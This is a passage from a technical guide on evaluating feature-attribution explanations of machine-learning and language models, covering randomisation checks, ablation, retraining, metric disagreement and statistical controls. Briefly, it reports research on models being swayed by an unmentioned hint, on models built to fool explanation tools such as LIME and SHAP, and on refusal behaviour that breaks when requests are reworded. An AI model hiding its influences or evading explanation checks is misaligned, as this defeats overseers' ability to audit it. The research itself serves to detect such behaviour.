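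They suggest that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence, but position may also explain the difference. The scores describe activations at the last token, and an appended word is always next to the end, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. Deleting the appended clause again would distinguish between the two explanations. The "wonderful" minus "awful" difference was also an imperfect measure, moving in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

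### Small steps and large steps

An explainer can avoid the probe by using the gradient of the language model's own output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared such gradients with the coefficients of linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities and adding numbers. Both the gradient and the test used the log-probability of the correct answer as the target output.

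They first steered 380 features by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The gradient predicted the right sign every time, and the median response was within about 0.1% of the predicted value. This agreement suggests the code works correctly, but it is almost mathematically guaranteed for steps this small, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value.

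The probes did badly even here. Their coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the response, and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the features, depending on the model.

Larger steps are a harder test of the gradient's predictions. Guo and colleagues steered each feature by one and by five times its largest activation in their test prompts. The table gives the share of features for which the response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half of that prediction, as a range over the four models.

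| How they chose the features | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical importance test | 4–24% | 65–74% |
| Largest probe coefficient | 7–15% | 39–60% |

So the gradient predicts the effects of changes fairly well when they are as large as those the model normally produces, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the effects of much bigger changes will be. These figures average the effects of steering up and down, so they don't show whether a feature responds more strongly in one direction.

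The gradient also ranked features better. Within each task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response at one maximum activation. It was in 16 of 28 cases for the gradient, 3 for the importance test and 1 for the probe coefficient.

Ablation gave a similar result. When ablating a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Each probe read only the last token of the prompt, where many features were never active. The probe therefore predicted that ablating those features would do nothing, even though they affected the answer through earlier tokens.

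Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between a probe's prediction and the gradient's has three sources. First, the model's response may be curved, so that its slope across prompts differs from its slope at each prompt. Second, the probe's weight on a feature may include the effects of other features that vary with it, as with x4 above. This alone can make a perfectly accurate probe useless for predicting the effects of interventions. Third, the size of the change made by ablation varies between prompts and may be largest where the model is most or least sensitive.

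### Rank the edits that reproduce a hint

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a hint changes a model's reasoning, even if the model never mentions it. Two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. Some prompts added, as a hint, that the user thought the writer was.

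1. Take a finished response and run the model on it twice, with and without the hint in the prompt. Because the response is fixed, any difference in the next-token probabilities comes from the hint.
2. Train a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer, so that the probabilities under one prompt move towards those under the other. Im and colleagues call the change at each token an edit event.
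3. Use Integrated Gradients to divide the improvement among the edit events, with no edits as the baseline.
4. Remove one edit event at a time and measure how much worse the match becomes.

For each response, they tested the five events with the largest scores and five random ones. The table gives the median rank correlation between the events' scores and the effect of removing each event.

| Events ranked by | Gemma | DeepSeek |
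|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP (a modified backward pass) | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The size of the edit is a good control, because large edits tend to have large effects whatever the explainer does. Integrated Gradients beat this control on both models, but it had the advantage of choosing half the events. Including five events with extreme scores also makes a high correlation easier to get. When Im and colleagues tested every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower, which they attribute to noise among the many events with small scores. The method seems useful for finding the few edits that matter most, but less useful for ordering the rest.

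Like a probe, the edits are not the language model's own computation. For DeepSeek, all the edits together reproduced only 47.8% of the hint's effect on the probabilities. Im and colleagues therefore also tested the unedited model. High scores had clustered on the question and on filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, so they replaced the model's activations at these tokens with its activations under the other prompt. This reproduced 16.2% of the effect for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as replacing activations at the same number of random tokens. They tested the ranking on the edits it explained before testing the resulting hypothesis on the language model. A probe's explanation needs to be tested in the same order, first on the probe and then on the language model.

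### Which tokens count as the output

A logit difference such as "wonderful" minus "awful" is a contrastive target that leaves out every other word. A feature that made GPT-2 more likely to continue with "great" or "dreadful" would seem to have no effect if it did not change the logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

Including more tokens avoids this, but makes the target less specific. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features that Qwen-3 models use when they store facts about a user. In one step, the model compares a new fact with an old one and outputs ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Mao and colleagues computed attributions for the logits of the most probable next tokens, using up to five that together covered at least 80% of the probability.

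The number of target tokens can vary between prompts. If the four most probable tokens had probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the first three would be enough, with a total of 90%. If the five most probable tokens had 10% each, they would total only 50%, so the tester would have to either use more than five tokens or accept less than 80% coverage.

Attributions for a group of logits can also be high for features that raise all of them, as x1 raises both A and B. A feature that made every memory command more likely could rank high without affecting the choice between UPDATE and NONE, which determines whether the old fact is kept.

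Mao and colleagues then ablated the ten features that recurred most across prompts and compared the result with ablating random features from the same layers. They recorded the probability of the most probable token. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for choosing a command and 0.004, indistinguishable from 0, for extracting a new fact. A fall in the probability of UPDATE doesn't show which token gained, so a tester who cares about lost memories should also record the probabilities of NONE and DELETE.

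The table compares what each study explained with what it measured.

| Study | What the scores explain | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pawar and colleagues | The model's answer | Whether the answer changes |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | A probe's sentiment score | "Wonderful" minus "awful" in GPT-2 |
| Guo and colleagues (gradients) | Log-probability of the correct answer | The same |
| Im and colleagues | Match with the probabilities under the other prompt | The same |
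| Mao and colleagues | Up to five logits | Probability of the top token |

Im and colleagues also restricted the vocabulary, but they used both prompts to choose the tokens. At each position, they kept the 64 most probable tokens under each prompt and the token that came next in the text, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. At 90% of positions, these tokens held at least about 99.3% of the original probability. Reporting this share is good practice because it shows how much of the output the test leaves out.

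### What the tests leave unmeasured

In the adviser task, the models could name only features of the client. The list of advisers stayed the same in every run, so neither the ranking nor the test could reveal whether a model tended to pick whoever came first. The test also can't show whether a model used its stated reasons while choosing an adviser, only whether its choices change as those reasons suggest.

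Tests on autoencoder features miss whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, because its sum of directions only approximates the activations and the remainder has no features to rank. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss features that back each other up, just as correcting one underinflated tyre out of four did nothing. In the memory study, Mao and colleagues kept the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, fixed during each ablation, so their near-zero result for extracting facts in the smallest model doesn't rule out an effect that depends on attention changing.

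Results on a test set also may not hold for other prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, while an ablation shows an effect on the prompts tested. Neither shows that the ablated features are the only ones that could produce the behaviour. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests in a test set, the model may still comply when someone rewords a request.

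## Combine the tests and interpret disagreements

Running every test on the same ranking usually gives mixed results. Some failures come from faults in the explanation, and others from the choice of output or the test itself. These causes are easier to separate if the tests are run in a sensible order, because some failures make every later result meaningless.

### A working order

1. Fix the target output, the baseline and what counts as a feature. This costs nothing and prevents failures that come only from a mismatch between the explainer and the tests.
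2. Run a randomisation check. If the scores don't depend on the model, the ranking can pass later tests only by luck.
3. Test sufficiency and necessity on the fixed model at a few cut-offs. Retrain only if the question is about what the data contain.
4. Change single features from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.
5. Compare the explanations of different outputs.

The randomisation check belongs near the start of the sequence because a few inputs are often enough to expose an explainer that ignores the model's weights. It does need much more computation than insertion and deletion curves, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) used only 100 images for it, compared with 1,000 for the curves.

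Removing groups of features can take more predictions than changing them one at a time. With 1,000 rows and 20 features, trying six step sizes on every feature takes 120,000 predictions. Testing sufficiency and necessity at five cut-offs each takes 10,000, but adding 20 random rankings for comparison raises that to 210,000. With 1,000 features, the group tests still take 210,000 predictions, while the single changes take 6 million. The group tests come first mainly because they show whether the model relies on any of the top-ranked features. If it doesn't, there is little point in studying each feature's direction and step size.

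The tester compares explanations across outputs last. Explanations for different classes may be similar either because the classes share evidence or because the explainer ignores the class, and the tester needs the single-feature responses to tell which.

Only a clear randomisation failure should end the sequence. A failure at a later step limits what people can use the ranking for, and the remaining tests may show why the failure occurred.

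| Test | What it varies | What a pass supports | What it cannot see | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Weights or training labels | The explanation depends on what the model learned | Whether the scores are right | Both models rely on the same features |
| Sufficiency, fixed model | Everything outside the top k | The top k can produce the output on their own | The order within the top k | The baseline creates a strange input |
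| Necessity, fixed model | The top m | The output depends on something in the top m | Which of the m features matter | Another feature provides a backup |
| Retraining | The features and the model | The kept features are informative | Whether the original model used them | Informative features remain after removal |
| Single-feature change | One feature, by a realistic step | The scores predict responses to steps of that size | Features that act only together | The step or baseline doesn't match the explainer's |
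| Comparison of classes | The class explained | The explanation depends on the class | Whether either explanation is right | The classes share evidence |
| Output remixing | The combination of outputs | The scores combine as the outputs do | Errors that combine in the same way | A correct change in the ranking looks like instability |

### The ranking for logit A

In the running example, a correct ranking can get mixed results. SHAP's scores for logit A change with the weights, so they pass the randomisation check if the tester compares the scores and not just the order of three features.

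The top pair, x1 and x2, also passes both group tests. This is weak evidence because there are only three possible pairs, so a randomly chosen pair would pass at least a third of the time.

When the tester changes one feature at a time, the effects on logit A match the explanation's scores, but the effects on the predicted label don't follow the same ranking. This is because x1 supports A and B equally, so changing it doesn't affect the difference between their logits. The ranking is therefore correct for logit A but doesn't explain why the model chose A over B.

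### Why a ranking passes one test and fails another

If a feature is sufficient but not necessary, another feature can usually produce the same output without it, as with the four underinflated tyres. A feature that is necessary but not sufficient usually works only in combination with others. For example, if the output is x1 times x2 and both equal 1, removing either feature gives 0, and so does keeping either one alone.

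The tester can distinguish these cases by removing each feature separately, adding up the effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of removing all the features at once. The table shows how much each output falls, with negative numbers for rises.

| Output | Removed separately | Sum | Removed together | How the features relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if any of four tyres is underinflated | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | They back each other up |
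| x1 × x2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | They need each other |
| Logit A | 3, 2 | 5 | 5 | They add up |
| (x1 − x2)² | −1, −1 | −2 | 0 | They cancel out |

The last row comes from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026). Both features equal 1, so the output is 0. Removing either feature raises the output to 1, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives both features a score of 0.

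A threshold can make features appear to interact when their contributions simply add up. For example, a model that outputs yes when 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5 needs both features to output yes. Recording the total instead of the yes-or-no decision shows that the contributions are additive.

A feature can also pass both group tests but move the output in the wrong direction. The group tests compare the input with the baseline, so they don't show what happens in between. For example, in the one-feature model that illustrated the impossibility theorem, the output rises to a peak and then falls as the feature increases. Removing the feature lowers the output, but so does raising it slightly.

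The tester can investigate by moving the feature to its baseline in several steps. If the output changes in the wrong direction only for small steps, the response is curved, and the score is still correct for the full move. If the output also changes in the wrong direction for the full move, the explainer may have discarded the scores' signs, the feature may interact with others, or the score may be wrong.

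A ranking can also pass for one output and fail for another because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all classes. Cai and colleagues describe features that raise a class's logit but lower its probability. Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, whose logits are both 0 until a feature adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The feature lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.27. An explanation of A's logit should give this feature a positive score, even though removing it raises A's probability.

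When two explainers disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explained the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then rerunning each with more samples to measure its approximation error. They would report the disagreement as real only if none of these checks accounts for it.

### Compare the results with chance

A deletion area of 4.5 means little until the tester knows what random rankings score. The simplest measure is the p-value, the chance that a random ranking would do at least as well. If the tester tries N random rankings and r of them match or beat the explainer's, the estimate is:

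p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

The features in the three-feature model can be ranked in only six orders. For logit A, the correct order has the smallest deletion area, but a random ranking would match it one time in six. So with three features, no test of the order can reach the usual 5% threshold, however good the explainer is. With four features there are 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042.

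For images, random pixels can be too easy a control because they are scattered, while an explainer's top pixels often form a patch. A pixel ranking from a different image is a harder control because it has similar clusters but no information about the image being explained.

The result also depends on which inputs the tester happened to choose. A bootstrap interval estimates how much.

1. For each input, subtract the average result for the random rankings from the explainer's result.
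2. Draw the same number of inputs at random, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Do this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the interval includes 0, the data don't clearly separate the explainer from chance. The same method works for comparing two explainers if both use the same inputs. When a dataset contains several recordings per patient, the tester should draw patients instead of recordings, because recordings from one person tend to be alike. The interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, so a retraining test also needs several runs, and Cai and colleagues averaged five runs.

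Features with tied scores also need a rule. If a tie between classes counts as a loss for A, SHAP gives x2 a score of 1 for the predicted label and gives x1 and x3 a score of 0. The top two features could be x2 and x1 or x2 and x3. Removing the first pair makes C win, while removing the second leaves A and B tied. Software often breaks ties between features by column order, which has nothing to do with the model. It is better to move the cut-off so that tied features stay together, or to average over many random tie-breaks.

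Testing many combinations makes it likely that some will pass by chance. Five cut-offs, four step sizes and five outputs give 100 comparisons, so about five would pass at the 5% level even if the ranking were worthless. To correct for this, Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The tester needs at least 1,999 random rankings to get a p-value as low as 0.05/100. Choosing one main comparison in advance takes much less computation.

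The choice of metric creates the same problem. The software toolkit Quantus offers more than 30 evaluation metrics, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). If 30 metrics were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false pass, a worthless explainer would pass at least one 79% of the time. Real metrics overlap, which lowers that figure, but a tester who reports only the best result still misleads the reader.

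The tester should write down the metric, its settings and the threshold for a pass before looking at any results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is a good model for the settings. For the faithfulness correlation metric, it specifies 50 random subsets, each covering 30% of the features, with the training average as the replacement value. The threshold should also require a minimum effect size, because with enough inputs even a trivial advantage over random rankings becomes statistically significant.

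### The metrics often disagree

If all the metrics measured faithfulness, they should rank explainers in roughly the same order. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular metrics correlated only weakly and that the explainer ranked first on one metric was often last on another.

*DocXEval* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in models that interpret documents. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation. Sensitivity-n, which compares the total score of n removed features with the change in the output, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the other faithfulness metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with the rest.

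Strong agreement among metrics such as AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all remove features and measure how the output changes. If the altered inputs are misleading, these metrics can all be wrong at once.

Infidelity instead measures the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how much the output will change. For example, a tester might remove the features of logit A one at a time.

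| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Ranking | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | correct | 0 |
| 30, 20, 0 | correct | 351 |
| 0, 0, 0 | none | 4.3 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes infidelity much worse than it would be if every feature scored 0. A tester who cares only about the ranking should rescale the scores first or use another metric.

However, infidelity sometimes agrees with other metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns each explanation into a small predictor and measures how well it reproduces the original model on new data. The study ranked four explainers in each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The new metric's average rank correlation was 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity. These correlations are moderate, so the choice of metric would often change which explainer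 ranked first.

### Checking the metrics themselves

When metrics disagree, some must be wrong or measure different things, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without known correct scores, most metrics can only show how an explainer compares with others. To validate a metric, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is better.

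Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with two metrics of their own in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. The metrics separate two mistakes an explainer can make: crediting features the model doesn't use, and missing features it does use.

Soundness = (total score of the credited features that are predictive) / (total score of all credited features)

Completeness = (predictive information in the credited features) / (predictive information in all features)

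This completeness is unrelated to the rule of the same name that SHAP's scores satisfy. If an explainer gave x1, x2 and x3 scores of 3, 2 and 1 for logit A, its soundness would be 5/6, because x3 has no effect, and its completeness would be 1. If we measure each feature's information by its contribution to the logit, scores of 3, 0 and 0 would have a soundness of 1 but a completeness of 3/5.

For a real model, nobody knows which features are predictive, so the researchers estimate soundness and completeness from accuracy. To estimate soundness, they add features in batches, starting with the highest ranked, until the model reaches a set accuracy, and treat any batch that barely improves accuracy as unpredictive. To estimate completeness, they remove every feature that scores above a threshold and measure how much accuracy falls.

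Interactions between features can make the soundness estimate wrong. If the output is x1 times x2 and the tester adds one feature at a time, x1 appears useless because it has no effect without x2. Larger batches reduce this problem, as the researchers note, but don't eliminate it.

They checked the metrics on a linear model with 200 features, whose correct scores they knew. They ran 1,000 trials deleting correct scores and 1,000 adding false ones. Soundness behaved as it should, staying at 1 after deletions and falling after additions. They predicted that deletions would lower completeness, but they report that explanations with deletions did better on it than the correct ones. The sentence reporting this result may contain a slip, but as written it contradicts their prediction, and they still conclude that both metrics worked as expected.

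They also altered the scores of explanations for an image classifier in ways that barely changed the ranking, then measured the distance between the resulting evaluation curves. A distance near 0 means the metric doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

| Metric | Smallest distance between curves |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.503 |
| Soundness | 0.183 |
| Deletion | 0.019 |
| ROAD (deletion with removed pixels filled in) | 0.014 |

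Li, Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their metrics, and it is for anyone who uses the sizes of the scores. But it isn't a fault in deletion as a test of a feature ranking, because such a test should give nearly the same result when the ranking has barely changed.

No explainer was best on both metrics. Extremal Perturbation had high completeness, while Grad-CAM had high soundness. The researchers suggest favouring completeness in medicine, where missing a relevant feature is harmful, and soundness where wrongly crediting a feature does more harm.

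### Retraining has its own faults

Retraining was meant to solve the problem of strange inputs, but its results can be hard to believe. In the original ROAR experiments, many popular explainers did no better than random. Cai and colleagues similarly found that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random on three image datasets with 90% of the features removed.

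Cai and colleagues trace much of this to the signs of the feature scores. Removing features from the highest signed score down leaves those with negative scores in place. A feature that counts against a class in the original model can still be informative about that class, so the retrained model uses it and remains accurate. Ranking features by absolute value avoids this problem. They also recommend keeping the top features instead of removing them, and updating only the model's final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this approach was 100 times faster than full retraining.

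The table gives the area between the accuracy curves for removing the least relevant features first and the most relevant first. Higher is better, and a random ranking should score about 0.

| Dataset and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
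| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to come first on theoretical grounds, and they treat the first three rows as evidence that the new tests work. When it did badly on SwinT, they blamed the explainer, suggesting that its path crosses regions with uninformative gradients or that interacting features cancel out. They may be right both times, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did do better, scoring 30.05. But if they use the expected order to validate the tests, they can't also use the tests as independent evidence for that order. Testing on a model with known scores would avoid this circularity.

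The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal an image's class. Li, Zhang and colleagues altered 70% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images in two ways. One removed a central circle, and the other removed the centre and a small area near the edge that depended on the class. Retrained models reached an accuracy of 0.66 with the first method and 0.88 with the second, because the second model could use the altered area near the edge to predict the class. The features an explainer selects also vary by class, so the same leak could lower its score in a removal test and raise it in a test that keeps the top features.

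Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) test explanations without altering inputs or retraining in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. Their metric, AXE, takes the top features for one input, finds the real rows with the most similar values for those features, and checks whether the model's outputs on those rows predict its output on the original input.

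Rawal and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs can favour particular explainers, since a tester can choose alterations that give SHAP or LIME a perfect score. Such tests can also reward false explanations when a model is built to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use. The researchers report that AXE detected this deception every time.

However, AXE, like retraining, can't distinguish x1 from x4, the copy that the model ignores, because both features pick out the same neighbours. If a protected attribute has an exact stand-in in the data, AXE can't show which of the two the model used. The only way to find out is to change them separately, which requires the unrealistic inputs that AXE was designed to avoid.

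### What a test report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores. It covers the output, the baseline, the random seeds and the results of at least one randomisation check, along with a measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Combined with the statistical controls above, it suggests that a report on a feature ranking should state:

- the model, the output the explainer scored and the output each test recorded
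- what counts as a feature, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores
- the baseline or replacement values, for the explainer and for each test
- the explainer's settings and random seeds, and how much its scores vary between runs
- the cut-offs, step sizes, classes and pass thresholds, and which of them the tester fixed in advance
- the results for random rankings, with intervals, the rule for ties and the number of comparisons
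- every test the tester ran, including the ones the ranking failed
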